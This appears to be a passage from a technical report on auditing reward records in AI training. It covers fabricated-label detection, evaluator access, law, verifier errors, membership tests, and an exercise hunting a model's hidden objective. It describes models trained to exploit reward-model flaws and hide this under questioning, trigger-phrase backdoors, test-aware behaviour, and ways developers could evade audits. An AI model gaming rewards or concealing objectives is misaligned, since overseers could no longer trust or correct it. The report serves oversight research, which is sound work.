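Suppose two honest raters choose the same answer 73% of the time, while a fabricated label matches an honest one half the time, by chance. With a fabricated share $f$, the expected agreement is

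$$0.73(1 - f) + 0.5f = 0.73 - 0.23f.$$

For 1,000 re-ratings, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.73 \times 0.27 / 1000}$, or about 1.4 percentage points. A shortfall only stands out from chance if it exceeds two standard errors, about 2.8 points, and that corresponds to a fabricated share of

$$f = \frac{0.028}{0.23} \approx 12\%.$$

If exactly 12% of the records were fabricated, an auditor who re-rated a sample would still miss the shortfall half the time. Tracing 24 records would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding fabrication on that scale, if the checks were perfect. Lowering the re-rating threshold to 1% would require about 150,000 new judgements.

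The calculation also assumes that the auditor knows the 73% agreement rate for honest labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* lists systematic differences between annotators as one reason preference data are noisy. If the auditor's raters agree with honest labels only 70% of the time because they come from another country or profession, the three-point shortfall may lead the auditor to suspect that 13% of the labels are fabricated when none are. The auditor can correct for this by having the same raters also judge comparisons whose labels have already passed tracing. That baseline has its own sampling error, so with 1,000 comparisons in each group, the threshold rises to about 17%.

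A competent forger is also unlikely to choose labels at random. If a language model writes the labels and they match honest ones 70% of the time, the gap is three points instead of 23, and 1,000 re-ratings would expose the forgery only if more than 94% of the labels were fabricated.

Re-rating works better on questions where honest raters rarely disagree. If they agree 95% of the time and fabricated labels match theirs only by chance, the threshold falls to about 3%. Re-rating also works better against reversed labels. In the first example, these match an honest rater only 27% of the time, so the threshold is about 6%. A panel of new raters can therefore help an auditor who suspects that a developer reversed clear-cut safety judgements. To find out whether a person or a model wrote the labels, the auditor has to trace their origin.

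### Screening the whole set

Statistical screens test records for patterns that fabricated data tends to contain. Auditors can run them on every record, so they may find a small cluster of forgeries that a random sample would miss.

Duplicate choices are the simplest sign of invented raters. An operator who needs 200 raters and has 20 may record each one's choices under ten keys, perhaps changing a few entries. Timing is another sign. Most people take about three minutes to read four 200-word answers, so a rater who chooses after ten seconds cannot have read them all, and one who chooses every 180 seconds for eleven hours is probably a program. Invented raters may also agree with one another more than real people do.

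How often such a screen flags honest raters depends on how many pairs of raters the auditor compares. Suppose 1,000 honest raters all judge the same 100 test pairs, and any two raters agree on each test pair with probability 73%. The chance that two given raters agree on 87 or more is only about 0.06%. But there are 499,500 pairs of raters, so about 300 of them will reach 87 by chance. The auditor can require more agreement before flagging a pair of raters, but then the screen will miss a forger who alters one choice in six.

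Research on online surveys suggests that screens miss a lot. The studies of crowd workers showed that AI agents can pass standard quality checks, that raters who rely on a language model can keep high approval ratings, and that the test for copied labels makes mistakes. A developer that fabricates records can also run the published screens on them and adjust the records until they pass, so the auditor should keep some tests secret until the developer has committed to its records.

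When fabrication is rare, even a good screen mostly flags real raters. If ten of 1,000 raters are invented, a screen that catches 90% of invented raters and wrongly flags 2% of real ones will flag nine invented raters and about twenty real ones. The auditor can reasonably trace all 29, but accusing the developer based on the flags alone would be unfair. The auditor also has to keep the traced suspects separate from the random sample, because the formula for $n$ only holds for records drawn at random.

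### Running a screen on hidden data

A screen needs access to every record, which a developer may refuse. ZkAudit avoids the need for this access. Its first stage is a proof of training. In the second stage, anyone can propose an audit function $F$. The developer computes $F(\text{data}, \text{weights})$ on the committed data and publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof that it is correct.

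For preference labels, $F$ could count the raters who made more than 500 choices in an hour, or return the highest agreement between any two raters. The auditor would learn only those numbers about the labels. Such functions don't involve the weights, so the developer could evaluate them without first proving the training run, which is still impractical for large language models.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested the system on image classifiers and a small film recommender. One audit checked whether the recommender ranked a given film lower than it should. The audit used a random sample to estimate the film's position among all films. Estimating it to within 5% took 600 samples and cost $0.42 in computing, while 1% took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. In another audit, the function compared features of all 1,020 training images in a flower collection with those of a copyright holder's image.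 That cost $108, or about ten cents an image. At that rate, a million labels would cost about $100,000, though comparing timestamps should take far less computation than extracting features from an image. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds.

The developer still has to agree to each $F$. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues accept that a developer may refuse to take part if the function would reveal the data. A series of harmless-looking functions could also reveal the data bit by bit. An auditor could agree on a budget in advance, such as fifty functions that each return one number, and choose the functions after the commitment.

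The ZkAudit paper also states that the system doesn't protect against manipulated data. An appendix on auditing Twitter's recommendations adds that the auditor must separately be convinced that the input data are valid, and suggests vSQL, a system for proving that a database answered a query correctly. For reward records, the database would belong to the developer, so its answers could pass this check even if the developer had invented the labels.

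### Who gets access

An auditor tracing reward records needs access to the developer's database, the rating company and the raters. The developer can hire the auditor, as companies hire accountants, but an auditor who hopes to keep a client may accept a weak explanation for a missing payment record. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, will directly fund evaluation work by the consultancy Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an evaluator inside a laboratory should have no other significant business with it.

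In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Their task would include assessing "training pipelines and processes". He also says that such evaluators can check whether a company follows the training practices it claims to follow, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A claim about who rated a model's answers is one such claim. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also adopt the approach, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

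Anthropic's arrangement with METR has gone furthest. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have had offices, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors since October. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. METR cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The customer data exclusion could matter here, because users' chat ratings may count as customer data and also serve as rewards. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists training information among the things too commercially sensitive to make public, so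 METR might see reward records but be unable to publish them. This need not be a great obstacle for a sample audit, since the important results are how many records the auditor drew and how many failed.

OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations on 16 November. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it told them they would receive "training and evaluation data" and other internal resources, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR's terms come closest to covering reward records. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will be able to sample rollouts, checkpoints and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. However, it will look for misbehaviour by the model, and the terms do not specify whether the rollouts include their rewards or who draws the sample. Apollo Research, which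 has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, will examine selected training data to judge whether training encouraged the model to work against its developers. The quoted terms do not cover rating companies or raters.

Researchers outside OpenAI immediately criticised the limits. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, who objects that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for such work exist yet. The rule on unapproved employees would seriously weaken an audit of reward records,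 because the most useful witness might be an engineer who saw colleagues generate labels with a model.

### What the law can demand

These pledges are voluntary. So is the White House accord of September 2026, in which the largest American AI companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since called for legislation requiring both auditing and embedded evaluators.

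Illinois already has such a law, SB 315, which requires large developers to have an independent party audit them every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. The audit covers compliance with the Act and the developer's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, payment may not depend on the result, and the auditor must get all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

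The developer's own commitments determine whether those materials include reward records. The Act requires the developer to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). If the framework stated that human experts had rated the model's answers about dangerous pathogens, an auditor could argue that a sample of those ratings was necessary to check it. The auditor would have little basis for that argument if the framework never mentioned raters. The state has no explicit right to see the unredacted audit report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

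Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand from the provider of a general-purpose model any additional information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it, or independent experts acting for it, evaluate the model, with access that can include source code. Providers must document how they obtained and selected their training data. Neither article mentions reward records, but the Commission could probably demand a sample of them to check that documentation. The Act doesn't require providers to collect raters' signatures or payment references, so a provider might truthfully reply that it has none.

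### Warning, collusion and fines

An announced audit gives the developer time to prepare. The early commitment stops the developer from changing the records, but it can still brief raters or hire people to pose over the telephone as raters who never existed. The auditor should interview raters soon after drawing the sample. The auditor can also ask the developer to open 3,000 records and then investigate only 299 of them, so that the developer doesn't know which raters to coach. An embedded evaluator with direct access to the database could draw and read records without asking the developer.

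Auditors also have limited time. If tracing a label takes half an hour, 299 labels take about 150 hours. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a colleague from another organisation had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. At eight hours a day, three people would have 144 hours in that time. To handle the volume of material, the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than that of human researchers. Doing the same in a sample audit would lower $s$, so the auditor would need more records.

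Collusion between the developer and the rating company defeats any check that relies on either of them, so the bank and the raters themselves are better sources. Collusion with the auditor is harder to detect from outside. A regulator could have a second auditor, whom the developer did not choose, draw a fresh sample from the same commitment. If the first auditor reported no fabricated records among 299 and the second found nine in a sample of the same size, that would suggest about 3% of the records are fabricated. At that rate, a careful auditor would find none only about once in 9,000 audits, so the regulator would have good reason to investigate the first auditor.

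Detection deters a developer only if the penalty exceeds the gain. In Illinois, fines go up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft, a supplier of software to governments. The following example assumes that fabricated labels make a required statement false and so count as a violation. A developer that fabricates 1% of the labels in a 50-million-dollar programme saves 500,000 dollars, so a fine of 1 million makes this unprofitable once the chance of detection exceeds 50%. With perfect checks, a sample of 69 records is enough to exceed that chance. But if the fabricated labels let the developer release a model early and earn an extra 10 million dollars, the fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

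The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, including for providers that answer a request under Article 91 with incorrect or misleading information. For a company with 20 billion dollars in revenue, the fine could reach 600 million dollars. A developer that gave the Commission forged labels could therefore be fined for the forgery, even if the Act did not require it to use human raters.

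## Testing whether the rewards were right and what they did to the model

An auditor who traces every sampled record to a real rater, server or program has good evidence that the records are genuine. But the rewards in them may still be wrong, and even correct rewards may produce a model that doesn't behave as the developer claims, so the auditor needs separate evidence on both points.

### A genuine record of a wrong reward

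In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a small task that shows how a genuine reward can be wrong. Each prompt contains six digits, all 1s and 2s, and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, the input 122112 becomes 122121121221. The verifier, the program that assigns the reward, checks only the last two digits, so it also gives a reward of 1 to 211212212121, whose first ten digits are all wrong.

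The developer can record this reward honestly, because the verifier ran and returned 1. A replay would return 1 again, and a proof of training would correctly include the update. Many of the faults that Zarov and colleagues found in their environments had the same effect. Human labels can also go wrong in this way. A rater who knows little about medicines can sign a sincere preference for an answer that overlooks a dangerous drug interaction.

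### Why the training record fits several answers

Moya and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot, in general, work out which rewards were wrong, even from a record of everything that happened in training. The record they define contains every prompt, sampled response and verifier label up to a given time, as well as the model's weights, probabilities, gradients and anything computed from them.

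Let $R(x,y)$ be the verifier's reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $c(x,y)$ be 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it isn't. The paper assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response, so

$$c(x,y) \le R(x,y).$$

Every way of filling in $c$ that satisfies this condition fits the verifier's labels. If the verifier accepted three responses, each could be right or wrong, so there are eight possible assignments, and for a thousand accepted responses there are $2^{1000}$.

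The rest of the record doesn't narrow these down. Two training runs could start from the same weights and use the same random numbers but differ in which accepted responses are correct. They would produce the same first response. The verifier is the same program in both, so it would return the same reward, and the optimiser would make the same update. Every later step would match for the same reason. The two records would be identical because $c$ never enters the computation.

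An alarm that relies on the record therefore goes off as often when every accepted response is correct as when some are wrong. Even if we know that some are wrong, the record can't show which ones. For any assignment $c_1$, the assignment $c_2 = R - c_1$ swaps the correct responses and the accepted errors, so a guess about any one accepted response is right under exactly one of the two. Attempts to repair training from the record alone fail for the same reason, since an update that makes errors rarer under $c_1$ makes correct responses rarer under $c_2$. Penalties that keep the model close to a reference copy can't guarantee a repair either, because they don't depend on which responses are correct.

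The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible assignment, but an auditor can still use what they know about the task. Anyone who reads the replacement rule in the digit task can work out the right answer and discard every other assignment. Reaching the same certainty about a long computer program that passes its tests could take days of expert work.

### How accepted errors spread

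The verifier rewards correct responses and accepted errors equally, so training may favour either. In the simplest case, the model can give one correct response, one accepted error and one rejected response, with probabilities $p_G$, $p_H$ and $1-p$, where $p = p_G + p_H$. If each response has its own adjustable score, Moya and colleagues show that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-p)(p_H - p_G).$$

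Training widens the lead of whichever accepted response is more common at the start. In a real network, responses share weights, so the outcome also depends on how similar the responses are. In the paper's simulations with shared weights, the verifier initially accepted two thirds of responses. When 10% of the accepted responses were wrong, training improved both reward and correctness. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout, although the reward kept rising.

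Moya and colleagues tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on the digit task. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned a reward. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses each. On new prompts, the share of responses that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. A developer could report the 99.4% and support it with authentic logs.

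### How much outside checking is needed

To tell the assignments apart, an auditor needs correctness labels from a source other than the verifier. In the experiment, the labels came from an exact check of all twelve digits. Moya and colleagues used the errors found by this check to estimate which weight changes make errors more likely, and steered each update away from those changes.

When every accepted response was checked, an average of 293 per run, 97.2% of the trained model's answers were correct. Checking a random quarter took 72 checks per run, and 95.2% of answers were still correct. The method includes a step meant to keep the correction from slowing the growth in acceptance. Without this step, training reached similar final results more slowly, so most of the benefit seems to come from the outside labels.

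The experiment doesn't show that 72 checks are enough for a large model. They covered a quarter of the accepted responses in a run of only 320, and the experiment didn't try a smaller share. A quarter of a million accepted responses would be 250,000 checks, and nobody has shown whether a large run needs that share or a much smaller one. With fewer checks, each error found must count for more, which makes the correction noisier. The experiment also used perfect labels, whereas human experts make mistakes.

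An auditor who only wants to know whether the verifier often accepts wrong responses needs much less. Before GRPO, 56% of the responses that the verifier accepted were wrong, so five random checks would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% of accepted responses were wrong, the auditor would need 299 perfect checks for a 95% chance of finding one, by the same formula as for fabricated records.

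The developer shouldn't supply these checks, because the auditor would then have to authenticate them too. For preference labels, the auditor also has to decide what counts as correct. A pharmacist, for example, can judge whether an answer about medicines is accurate, but having ordinary raters redo the comparisons mainly measures whether raters agree, and they may all share a mistake.

### What the finished model reveals about its prompts

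Training leaves traces in a model that an auditor can look for without relying on the developer's logs. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* presents DIBA, a method for testing whether a given prompt was used in training. The auditor has the finished model and its earlier version each answer the prompt eight times. DIBA compares how often the two models succeed and how far the probabilities of individual tokens have moved. A small classifier then turns the differences into a score.

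This requires a lot of access. The auditor needs the finished model's token probabilities, a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning or a close equivalent, and a working copy of the verifier. For the main results, the auditor also had examples from the same source that were known to be in or out of the training set.

The experiments used mathematics problems, two Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and both GRPO and DAPO. DIBA scored a random training prompt higher than a random unused prompt 71 to 84% of the time. With a threshold that flagged only 0.1% of unused prompts, it found 7 to 15% of the training prompts. If a developer had used 100 of 10,000 suspected prompts, the test would flag 7 to 15 of the 100 and about ten unused ones, so roughly half of the flags would be wrong.

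The test is more useful for a whole collection. Suppose a developer denies training on a set of 1,000 safety questions. The test should flag about one question if the denial is true, and between 73 and 154 if the developer used them all. These figures assume that the error rates measured on mathematics problems also hold for the safety questions, which the auditor would have to check.

DIBA's scores were close to chance on prompts that the model could already solve every time, because GRPO learns almost nothing from a group of equal rewards. Most false alarms came from easy prompts on which the model had improved by training on other prompts. A classifier built for GRPO transferred badly to DAPO and vice versa, and results were much weaker when the auditor could see only the model's text. A developer that lets outsiders see only text can make the test harder still by having another model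 paraphrase the answers.

Even a correct result shows only that training used the prompt. It doesn't show which rewards the developer recorded for the responses. DIBA also doesn't extend to subjective preferences, because it needs a program that can check answers. For preference labels, the same paper describes an earlier test, PREMIA, which computes

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{preferred})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{preferred})} - \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{rejected})},$$

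where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities of a response before and after training. Suppose the developer committed to a label in favour of the cautious answer about the medicines, but training halved that answer's probability and doubled the reckless one's. The score is $0.5 - 2 = -1.5$, which suggests that the developer trained on something else, though other labels could also have caused the change. If the developer had forged the label before committing to it, the record and the model would agree, and the score would be positive.

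### Four teams search for a hidden objective

An auditor can also study the model's behaviour and try to work out what training taught it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise at Anthropic that tested how well this works. One group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective, and four teams that knew nothing about the training tried to find it.

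The training began with documents written by a language model, including fake paper abstracts and company memos. They described 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers fine-tuned the model on examples that exploited 47 of the flaws, then trained it by reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model with those 47 flaws. To make the model conceal this, they included a flaw that gave very low scores to answers admitting such influences, and they trained the model against questions designed to expose the objective.

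The finished model also exploited the five flaws that the researchers had left out of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They concluded that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly. No reward had reinforced those five behaviours, so an auditor could have authenticated every reward record without finding them. When the researchers skipped the documents, the model showed much less of this behaviour.

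A sparse autoencoder breaks down a network's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue it.

| Team | Access | Route to the hidden objective | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
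| 2 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder and prefill attacks | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefill attacks, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Questions to the model only | Not found | Over 14 | Over 70 |

Teams 1 to 3 succeeded by finding the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of a collection of 4.5 million texts. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning could have replaced the sparse autoencoder in Team 1's solution. Team 4 noticed odd behaviour but identified less than 15% of the behaviours the objective produced. It struggled partly because it couldn't rule out that the developer had trained each quirk directly. With the training data, it could have ruled out many such explanations.

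The successful teams therefore depended on honest records. A dishonest developer could have removed the roughly 450 documents before handing over the collection. Even in this exercise, the teams received only the highest-scoring quarter of the reinforcement learning episodes, and none of the episodes that trained the model to resist probing questions.

Four teams of different sizes and backgrounds are too few for a firm comparison. The task may also have been unusually easy for teams with data, because the documents stated the flaws outright. Marks and colleagues believe Team 4 could have succeeded in principle, since the model would list all 52 flaws when asked about the fictional Oxford study that discovered them.

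Later work has used AI agents instead of human teams. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and further trained to resist disclosing it. The agents did best with tools for questioning the model through its ordinary inputs and outputs, which is more encouraging for outside auditors than Team 4's failure. But each tool's usefulness varied greatly with how the target model had been trained, and the agents sometimes failed to make good use of tools that produced accurate guesses.

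An audit's findings also depend on the questions asked. The instructions for an AI auditor in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) state that many inserted behaviours appear only in certain kinds of tasks, so answers to general auditing questions cannot reveal them. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) notes that what an automated auditor draws out of a model can depend on the background information the auditor receives.

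### Behavioural tests instead of authenticated rewards

A regulator who worries about dangerous medical advice could ignore the reward records and test the model on questions about medicines. This measures what the regulator cares about, whereas an authentic reward may be wrong or have no effect on the model. In the digit experiment, the training failure could not be detected from the complete training record, but it was obvious once 128 test answers, four for each of 32 prompts, were scored for correctness.

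Behavioural tests also work if the developer never collected signatures or has lost its logs. The auditor only needs to know that the tested model is the one in use, which a commitment to the weights can help establish. If 2,995 randomly chosen medicine questions produce no dangerous answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model answers fewer than 0.1% of such questions dangerously, assuming the auditor recognises every dangerous answer.

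That figure holds only for questions like those in the test. Suppose a developer trains the model to recommend a harmful dose whenever a prompt contains a specific three-word sequence. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{12}$ such sequences, so a million random guesses would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one. The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. *Audit tools of the trade* cites a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*.

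No behavioural test can establish where the rewards came from. If a language model writes the same preference labels that paid raters would have given, training from the same weights and random seed produces the same model, which gives the same answers to every test. If the developer says that human experts rated its safety data, only evidence about the raters can support that claim.

Behavioural tests are better evidence than authenticated rewards for claims about a model's typical answers in an area where the auditor can sample realistic questions. They are a poor substitute when the claim is about the raters or the absence of a rare, deliberately hidden behaviour. To look for hidden behaviour, the auditor can use genuine and complete records to decide what to test. For example, if 2,000 preference labels favour harmful doses and their prompts all contain the same three words, the auditor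 can find the phrase by searching the records, then ask the model a few questions to see whether the phrase has an effect.
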